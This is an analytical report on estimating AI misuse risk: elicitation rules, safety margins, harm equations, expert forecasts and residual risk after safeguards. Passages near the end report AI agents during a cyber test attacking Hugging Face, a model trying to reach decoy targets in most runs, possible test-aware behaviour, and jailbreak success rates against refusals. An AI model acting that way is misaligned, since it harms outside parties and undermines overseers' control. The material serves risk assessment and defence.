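The case shows that at least one group of real attackers was willing to bother with elaborate elicitation. The group built its scaffold around a commercial product, not an open-weight model, so an evaluator who tested the product only as Anthropic sold it would have missed the configuration the attackers used. The case doesn't show how much the scaffold added, because nobody ran the same campaign without it. It is also weak evidence about criminals with less money and skill than a state-sponsored group.

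### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following the Code, which is voluntary. Those who sign it accept both standards of elicitation. They must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, for example by fine-tuning it and adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools. They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in their risk scenarios, and match the tools and scaffolds they expect the model to have in use.

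The Code's wording about misuse actors sets a minimum, but developers write the scenarios themselves, so a developer that considers only clumsy attackers could meet that minimum with little effort. The requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this, and it becomes more demanding as techniques improve. The Code does not specify how many attempts, tokens or training runs are enough.

These duties became easier to enforce in 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Later in August, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's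 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of these requests concerned independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Code seems not to have been renumbered or replaced, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, still interprets the commitments of the 2025 text.

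The United States has only voluntary federal guidance on this point. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft on misuse risk, which recommends that developers describe likely attackers before they train a model, fits the second standard better than the first. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, said the second draft added an appendix on evaluating models. The public consultation closed in March 2025, and the entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation database, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no later step.

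### How firm are the companies' own promises?

Developers also publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on the analysis and evaluation of risk, the weakest of the four areas assessed. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to predict what a developer would do if a new scaffold raised a model's score.

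The scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than it has written. The scores also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

The wording now has legal consequences in California, where a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague promises, since a promise to test with a particular budget is easier to break than a promise to test appropriately.

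Leading companies' practices also vary. OpenAI came close to the second standard in its gpt-oss study, which assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. According to Wei and colleagues, Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts per task in the cyber tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 12 in OpenAI's tests of o3. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code, mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A shared reporting format would make such choices easier to compare.

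### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for the gap between what evaluators found and what an attacker might find later. The developer acts before the measured score reaches the level it considers dangerous. Under the Code, the margin must account for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and possible safeguard failures. The Code does not specify a size, but it suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been.

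A developer could turn that suggestion into a number. Suppose it considers a score of 60% on some test dangerous. It has retested ten earlier models six months after their release, using the best scaffolds then available, and their scores had risen by 3 to 22 percentage points. If it set its margin at the largest rise, 22 points, it would act at 38%. If the scores rose only because computing had become cheaper, the developer could estimate how long the margin would last. In AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% to 30% as its budget grows 25-fold, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 points. If the price of tokens halved every year, an attacker with a fixed amount of money would use up an 11-point margin in two years.

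Such calculations work only for gradual improvements. A margin cannot make up for leaving out a tool that the task requires, and no reasonable margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump in Project Naptime.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a related weakness in company frameworks. The first versions of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework explicitly relied on a "safety buffer", and OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. This buffer is the interval between a model's first, milder warning signs and the point where it becomes dangerous, which gives the developer time to respond. But the interval may be shorter than the time between tests, or the warning signs and the dangerous ability may appear together. A better scaffold could cause the second problem by improving a model's performance on easy and hard tasks at the same time.

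### When should evaluators test again?

Since a margin can't cover every improvement, evaluators also need rules for when to test again. Developers that follow the European Commission's Code must run lighter tests at "trigger points" they choose in advance, such as dates, stages of development, or increases in training compute, inference budgets or access to tools. A stricter rule requires them to update the report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable if that explanation no longer holds, for example because of "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing it. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

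One exception deserves caution. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed, partly on the basis of "light-weight benchmarks". Two models with nearly equal scores on a simple test may differ greatly once they have tools, as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo did in Project Naptime. (The Code also requires that the developer know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, but a developer that has run only simple tests may not know of one.)

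Many improvements will come from outsiders, without a release date to alert developers. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards for agents, code-sharing sites and research papers, and retest their released models when a promising technique appears. This takes less work than searching for every possible scaffold in advance. It will miss techniques that attackers keep secret, so developers would also need information from investigations of actual misuse, such as the one that uncovered the espionage campaign.

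### Does maximum elicitation exaggerate the risk?

Critics can fairly say that maximum elicitation simulates an attacker who doesn't exist. Evaluators may remove safeguards, hire specialists, spend heavily on computing and tell the model whether each answer is right. A developer that treats the result as the risk from an ordinary user could withhold or restrict a useful model for no benefit. Barnett and Thiergart add that capable attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend months on an AI model that is no better than their own staff. They think this changes once a model gives those attackers abilities they lack, or lets them automate attacks on a much larger scale.

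The main reply is that an expensive set-up gets cheaper over time. Anyone can copy a published scaffold, and Goemans and colleagues cite groups with modest resources that have already built capable ones. Falling computing prices also lower the cost. In the invented case at the start of this section, the specialists spent most of their $2 million finding a set-up that works. If they published it, the lone criminal would pay only to run it.

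That reply is strong for cyberattacks but weaker where the set-up includes things that people can't copy. Publishing a scaffold does not give anyone classified data, a lab or years of laboratory experience. Even in cybersecurity, some scaffolds need an expert to operate them. An evaluator should therefore identify which parts of a set-up can spread, and assume that only those parts will become widely available.

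How far ahead evaluators should look depends on whether the developer can restrict access after release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test for the attackers it expects over the next few months, add a safety margin, and tighten access if a new scaffold appears. The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, so it has to consider the scaffolds, prices and fine-tuning data that attackers may have for as long as the model remains worth using. When deciding whether to publish weights, a reasonable starting point is the result of the most determined elicitation available today, though even that estimate may be too low.

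## How is a capability score turned into an estimate of harm?

Even the most determined elicitation produces only a success rate on a test. Turning that rate into an estimate of harm takes a fuller version of the earlier equation, which counts attackers and their attempts separately:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × average damage per success

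### An invented attack with three steps

Suppose that 50 groups each attempt the same cyberattack twice a year. The attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Each probability assumes that any earlier steps succeeded, so the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. The 100 attempts a year produce four successes on average. If each success causes $1 million in harm, the expected harm is $4 million a year.

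An AI model with tools raises the probability of the second step to 0.6. If every group has the model, 12% of attempts succeed and the expected harm is $12 million. Help with the first step would matter less, because even raising its probability to 1 would only double the expected harm.

If only a quarter of the groups have the tools, and the model is no use without them, the analyst averages over the two configurations:

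(¼ × $12 million) + (¾ × $4 million) = $6 million

Tools may also save time. If groups with tools make four attempts a year instead of two, the $12 million estimate doubles to $24 million and the average rises to $9 million. An analyst who averaged the attempts and the success rates separately would get 50 groups × 2.5 attempts × 6% × $1 million per success, or $7.5 million. This is too low because the groups that make more attempts also have a higher success rate. Calculating the harm for each configuration before averaging avoids this error.

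The three step probabilities need similar care, because multiplying their averages can understate the harm when some groups are better at every step. Suppose the probabilities came from three separate tests that every group took. Half the groups are skilled and pass at rates of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.7, while the others pass at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, but skilled groups complete the whole attack 19.6% of the time and the others 0.1%, for an average of almost 10%. The expected harm without AI would be nearly $10 million, not $4 million. An analyst with just the three averages could rule out only figures above $20 million.

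### How SaferAI builds a baseline

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the nonprofit SaferAI, applies this equation to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to benefit from AI. Because they chose attacks likely to benefit from AI, their results can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

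For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the risk in a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. One scenario concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent the software from a larger criminal operation, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 renters, or "affiliates", of all sizes. They assumed that 200 were groups of about ten, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the groups still included both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

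To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving between machines. They kept the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and estimated the chance of succeeding at each one given success at the previous one. For the ransomware scenario the product was 6.4%. With 200 attempts per group and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the baseline is:

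10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Conditioning on the previous tactic avoids the error in the three-test example, as long as an attacker must complete all the earlier tactics to reach the next one. But real attackers repeat tactics and change their order, so an expert who gives one probability for "moving between machines" has to average over every time the attacker might do it.

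Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against known ransom payments. Their assumptions imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year. If all affiliates earned at the same rate per person, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of affiliates is a rough guess, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, with recovery costs making up the rest.

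### From benchmark tasks to expert judgements

Murray and colleagues linked these quantities to AI capability using two benchmarks, Cybench (the set of capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (real software flaws that companies had paid people to report). They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

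Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited, nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again on their own. This is a form of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from one another without pressing them to agree. The specialists worked only on the ransomware scenario, because it alone required 50 such judgements from each person, covering ten quantities and five tasks.

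The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. LockBit, once the largest such operation, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't reduce. Others thought newcomers could use old, published ransomware without joining an operation. The specialists also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

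An expert who is far from the group's view should usually be less certain. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between each expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range. It averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing. The sample was also small, with nine volunteers, and the wide ranges probably still understate the uncertainty.

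For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated the experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the equation multiplies its terms, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones.

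The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this agreement is not very reassuring because all five were the same AI model with different instructions. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the question said it could also solve the easier ones.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying nine or ten best guesses gives a single number with no indication of how wrong it might be. Murray and colleagues therefore represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. In these networks, the attackers, attempts, tactics and damage depend on the benchmark results. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values, repeating the process many times. This technique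 is called Monte Carlo sampling. Using one expert per draw matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to do more damage.

Sampling also corrects for lopsided ranges. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of ransomware groups could be anything from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the average is 13.5. A calculation based only on most likely values would leave out the extra 3.5 groups. (Murray and colleagues allow a small chance of values outside that range, so their own average would probably be a little higher.)

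The simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario were:

| Expected annual harm | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the best AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| With AI that has mastered both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely figure for late 2025, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this does not mean that AI added nothing, because the baseline is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average. The range matters more than the peak. The estimate for late 2025 varies by a factor of about 200 from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the ranges in the two rows overlap almost completely.

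Even this range may leave out the worst attacks. Pain and Romanosky (2026), researchers at the Geneva Association (an insurance think tank) and RAND, report that the median annual loss from a cybersecurity breach is nearly $3 million, but that the largest tenth of losses in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. If both figures describe the same events, the average loss is at least about $4 million, so using the median as the damage per successful attack would underestimate the harm.

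A long tail of losses also affects which summary of the risk is useful. In the three-step example, suppose that 99 of every 100 successes cost $0.5 million each and the other costs $50 million. The average is still about $1 million, but half of the expected harm comes from the rare disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4% with four successes and about 11% with 12. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to judge, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a certain loss to an expected value.

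### Seven scenarios out of nine

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than at baseline.

| Attack | Attacker | Chance of success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect a company's payments | amateur | higher | higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | one to three people | not higher | higher |
| Stealing login details to sell | one to three people | higher | higher |
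| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | criminal syndicate | higher | higher |
| Ransomware, smaller company | criminal syndicate | higher | higher |
| Ransomware, large company | criminal syndicate | higher | lower |
| Sabotage, smaller electricity network | state-level group | higher | higher |
| Sabotage, large electricity network | state-level group | higher | higher |
| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | leading state's top unit | not higher | lower |

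A capability test would give the wrong impression of the second and sixth rows. AI did not improve the thieves' chance of success with purchased passwords, but the risk rose because they were expected to attack more often or in greater numbers. The chance of success against large companies rose, but the total risk fell.

The method probably accounts for part of the two falls. The simulated experts said that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. Suppose a simulated expert estimates that there are between 5 and 15 groups, most likely 10. The best guess is the same as in the baseline, but the average drops from 13.5 to 10. If the averages of all four terms in the equation dropped by the same proportion, the estimated risk would fall by 70% without any change in the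 best guesses. The same fault could make the increases in the other scenarios too small.

Murray and colleagues calculated how much each of the four terms contributed to each change. Because the terms multiply, they compared logarithms. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, harm rises sixfold, and the attempts account for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the rise. No term dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would increase the risk of arrest.

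In the ransomware scenario, going from late-2025 AI to AI that has mastered both benchmarks raised the most likely number of groups from 12 to 18 and the attempts per group from 215 to 250. The most likely chance of success rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. The ransom hardly changed, because the simulated experts thought it depended on what the victim could afford.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the results can still help compare risks and set priorities. That would be reasonable if the errors were similar in every scenario, but the narrowing of ranges causes the largest errors where the baseline was most lopsided. A defender could use the list of steps to find weak points, but should not rely on the ranking of the nine scenarios.

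### Where do tools and scaffolds enter?

SaferAI's network has no separate inputs for tools, scaffolds, computing budgets or fine-tuning. These affect the estimate only through the benchmark score, so whoever runs the benchmark in effect chooses the attackers' configuration. Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of the AI system and that no safeguard hinders them. These assumptions correspond to the $12 million estimate in the three-step example, not the $6 million one.

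An analyst can enter several capability levels into the network, with a probability for each. For example, they could assign 25% to the score with tools and 75% to the score without. Murray and colleagues used a single level for each benchmark.

Those levels came from different systems. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic gave it. For BountyBench, they used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running o3 with up to three attempts per task. Their "state-of-the-art" attacker therefore has a composite AI system that nobody has tested. They think they probably underestimated the best AI available, because the BountyBench results did not yet include newer models.

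Converting a score to a capability level adds another distortion. Codex found five of the BountyBench flaws, which Murray and colleagues had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Codex had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. For the human experts, who judged fewer tasks, Murray and colleagues used one that their appendix ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is right, they should have used a much easier task under their own rule.

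A score from the wrong configuration can make the final estimate too low. Suppose experts judge that a model scoring 20% on a benchmark would raise the probability of success at the second step of the invented attack from 0.2 to 0.25, and that one scoring 60% would raise it to 0.6. The evaluators test the model without tools and it scores 20%, so they estimate the harm at $5 million. If attackers can easily attach tools that raise its score to 60%, the estimate should be $12 million. Project Naptime shows that the gap between scores can be even wider.

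Using the highest available score can produce the opposite error, an overestimate of harm. A scaffold tuned for capture-the-flag tasks may raise the score without helping much against a real network, where defenders respond. And if the experts already assumed that attackers would add their own tools, an estimate based on a score obtained with tools will include their benefit twice. Evaluators can avoid both problems by describing the configuration to the experts and running the benchmark with the same one. If attackers use different configurations, evaluators would need a score and a set of judgements for each, which would mean many more questions for experts who already have 50 to answer.

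### Do high scores lead to more attacks?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object to treating success on a benchmark as evidence of risk. A score gives some indication of how well a tool might work, but attackers must also want to use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, allows many attacks at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

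Their main example is phishing. ChatGPT could write convincing emails from November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service offering free web domains. This suggests that attackers were short of domains, not of well-written emails. Scammers may not want good writing, since an obviously suspicious message helps them find the most gullible people.

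Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 realistic requests for technical help with parts of an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of them and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, because the models mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had the skill to use them.

The distinction between capability and risk is sound, but that conclusion also rested on judgement, since nobody had measured how often attackers used such help or what they gained from it. It also concerned chatbots from 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that more automation could change their conclusion. RAND later found that people without cyber expertise can solve capture-the-flag challenges with a coding agent, which suggests that it might.

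Murray and colleagues accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage separately. They would prefer to measure these in controlled trials, but these are expensive, can't include a state's best hackers, and cover only AI systems that already exist. They also argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

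This answers only part of the objection. The equation includes adoption, but the experts have to estimate it from tests of hacking skill. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, which phishing depends on. The modellers used Cybench to estimate the size of ransoms, though they conceded that neither benchmark was likely to be closely related to it.

Phishing also had the largest increase of SaferAI's nine scenarios, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found little sign of an increase in crime figures. Both findings may be right, because SaferAI's scenario involves researching a victim and altering a genuine invoice, and it assumes AI from late 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI's companion paper, suggests checking predictions against yearly figures and reviewing a risk model if it predicts ten times as much damage but the figures don't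 rise.

Crime figures are an imperfect check because victims often conceal attacks and defenders adapt. SaferAI's risk models leave out that adaptation, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. In the three-step example, if companies responded to AI-assisted attacks by halving the success rate of the first step, the harm would fall from $12 million to $6 million. An analyst who then saw less damage than predicted could not tell whether the model had overestimated the attackers or the defenders had improved.

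### Can the same method work for biology?

SaferAI intends its method to cover biological weapons as well, but their baseline is much harder to establish than that of ransomware attacks, which criminals attempt thousands of times a year. For a kind of biological attack that has never happened, the historical record provides only an upper limit on its annual rate. Fifty years without one would make a rate of 6% a year unlikely, but would be compatible with 1% or 0.001%. If AI doubled the risk, the expected harm could therefore differ a thousandfold depending on which baseline the analyst chose.

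An estimate can also start from a human trial instead of a benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how Righetti and Halstead begin with a hypothetical trial result, in which AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. They then estimate how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. This approach avoids having to guess how a test score relates to people's success in a laboratory.

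The estimate still depends on how many of those people would attempt an attack, and neither benchmarks nor laboratory trials can narrow that down. Suppose a country has a million such graduates, so that a ten-point rise makes 100,000 more of them capable. If one capable person in ten million attempts an attack each year, the rise adds 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. If one in a million does, it adds one a decade.

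## How much does the estimated risk fall when a factor is controlled?

A developer can try to lower one term of the harm equation, the success rate, by restricting the tools or features that raise it. Evaluators who predict the effect by testing the model without those tools may overestimate it, because the test removes the tools from every run, while in practice a restriction usually leaves some people with the same tools or equivalents. The risk that remains after a control is applied is called residual risk.

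In the earlier four-rate example, people with the model succeed 30% of the time with tools and 2% without them. Since 60% of them have tools, 18.8% succeed overall. If those rates stay the same, the residual risk depends only on how many people still have tools:

risk with the model = 2% + 28 points × share of people who still have tools

| Restriction on tools | Share who still have tools | Success rate |
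|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 18.8% |
| Partial, and nobody finds a substitute | 20% | 7.6% |
| Partial, and half of those blocked find a substitute | 40% | 13.2% |
| Perfect | 0% | 2% |

The test without tools suggests that a restriction could cut the risk by 16.8 percentage points. If the restriction only partly succeeds and people can use substitutes, it cuts the risk by 5.6 points, a third as much.

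### Coverage, reliability, substitution and duration

To get from the test result to a realistic figure, an analyst has to estimate four things: the share of tool users the restriction applies to (coverage), how often it stops them (reliability), the share of blocked users who find an equivalent (substitution), and how long the restriction keeps working (duration).

Suppose that 100 people have the model and 60 have tools. Of those 60, 48 use the developer's own tools and 12 have separate copies, so coverage is 80%. The restriction stops 40 of the 48, a reliability of 83%, and 20 of the 40 then find substitutes. Forty people still have tools: the 12 with their own copies, the eight who got past the restriction and the 20 with substitutes. For any given moment:

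share who still have tools = original share × [1 − coverage × reliability × (1 − substitution)]

Because the terms multiply, improving one of them may reduce the risk only slightly. If the developer made this restriction perfectly reliable, the risk would fall only from 13.2% to 12.1%. If reliability stayed the same but nobody could find a substitute, the risk would fall to 7.6%. A developer could therefore spend heavily on blocking attempts to get around its safeguards and barely change the risk, because people can use a substitute instead.

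Substitutes may be worse than the original. If people with substitutes succeeded 16% of the time instead of 30%, the risk would be 10.4%. But the people who find substitutes are probably more skilled than those who give up. Suppose that before the restriction, half of the 40 blocked people succeeded 50% of the time and the other half 10%, and that only the skilled half find equally good substitutes. The restriction then cuts the overall risk only from 18.8% to 17.2%, because it mainly stops people who were likely to fail anyway.

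A substitute can also be a different way to get the same ability. For example, a model trained on filtered data can still answer from a document that a search tool retrieves. An analyst estimating substitution should therefore look for other ways to do the task as well as other copies of the tool.

### When "no internet access" is wrong

A factor may not be controlled even during a test. OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it would have been wrong to assume that they could not reach the internet.

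Such a mistake can distort an estimate in two ways. First, it can make tools appear to add less than they do. If a tenth of the runs without tools in the four-rate example had them without the evaluators knowing, the success rate would be 4.8% instead of 2%, and the tools would appear to add 25.2 points instead of 28. Evaluators should therefore check what a model connected to during a test, not just its intended settings. Second, treating isolation as certain can make the test itself appear less dangerous than it is. If isolation failed in only one run in 1,000, a developer that made 100,000 runs a year should expect about 100 failures.

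After the incident, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused some training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This is some reassurance about the products, but those safeguards did not protect Hugging Face from a research system, so an estimate of coverage has to include the developer's own laboratories.

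OpenAI also built a test with decoy targets, based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

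### Forecasts of biological risk with and without controls

Researchers can't measure how much a control reduces harm from biological attacks by counting past cases, so they have asked experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised it under various assumptions about what AI could do and which protections were in place.

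| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The protections cut the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. The 1.5% figure belongs to a different scenario. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would fall from 1,250 to 400 a year.

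Those protections are demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Governments and companies might not adopt these measures, and the 0.4% estimate applies only if all of them are in place. It therefore doesn't show what DNA screening would achieve if capable open-weight models were already available.

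On related questions, forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In a later survey of 77 forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial, but only 5% did.

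The trial's results changed the forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These forecasts covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and controls on AI misuse would do little about many laboratory accidents.

In the initial survey for the trial, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, a control that halved the risk would save 2.5 expected lives a year if the risk were 0.005% and 500 if it were 1%. People who agree on how well a control works could therefore still disagree about whether it is worth the cost.

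### How much can DNA screening catch?

Companies that screen orders for genetic material compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who is buying it. This protects against a person who has a good plan from a model but can't make the material themselves. It works whichever model the person used, including an open-weight model with no safeguards.

The rules have not applied to everyone. A United States framework published in 2024 covered only purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it. The experts forecast 0.4% for a much broader legal requirement.

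Market share can also overstate how much protection screening provides. Suppose companies that handle 80% of orders screen them and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If attackers choose companies in the same proportions as other customers, a dangerous order has a 76% chance of being stopped. If half of attackers instead sought out a company that did not screen, the overall chance would fall to 38%. A legal requirement to screen could therefore reduce risk by more than the number of newly covered orders suggests, because it would cover the companies that attackers were most likely to choose.

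AI can weaken the screening itself. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that protein-design software could alter the sequences of known toxins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. Updated programs caught most of the altered sequences, but not all. The study found a gap in detection, but it was done on computers and did not show that the altered toxins would function, so it did not measure how much the gap increases the risk of an attack. It also shows that an estimate of screening's reliability can go out of date when design software improves.

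### Restricting GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

A developer that hosts its own model can restrict a feature without withholding the whole model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity under its safety policy. According to OpenAI, Astra with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly but, according to Fortune (2026), limited its most advanced cyber features to a handful of partners. It planned to give approved defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some of the safeguards.

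OpenAI compared how many tasks Astra completed with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue:

| Type of task | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks that a system's owner has authorised | 7.4% | 76.9% |

This is strong evidence that the safeguards change what the product does, because the model is the same in both columns. But the tasks represent defensive work, and a real attacker would disguise the request or keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra against jailbreaks. Without the product's filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

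Even that refusal rate would give limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse every version of the same request. The product also adds filters, monitoring and account bans, and a single useful answer may be far from enough for an attack. OpenAI reports that four outside organisations looked for jailbreaks in the protected model and found none that met its criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new ones that produced help with exploits. It added protections against them, though attackers can keep searching long after testing ends.

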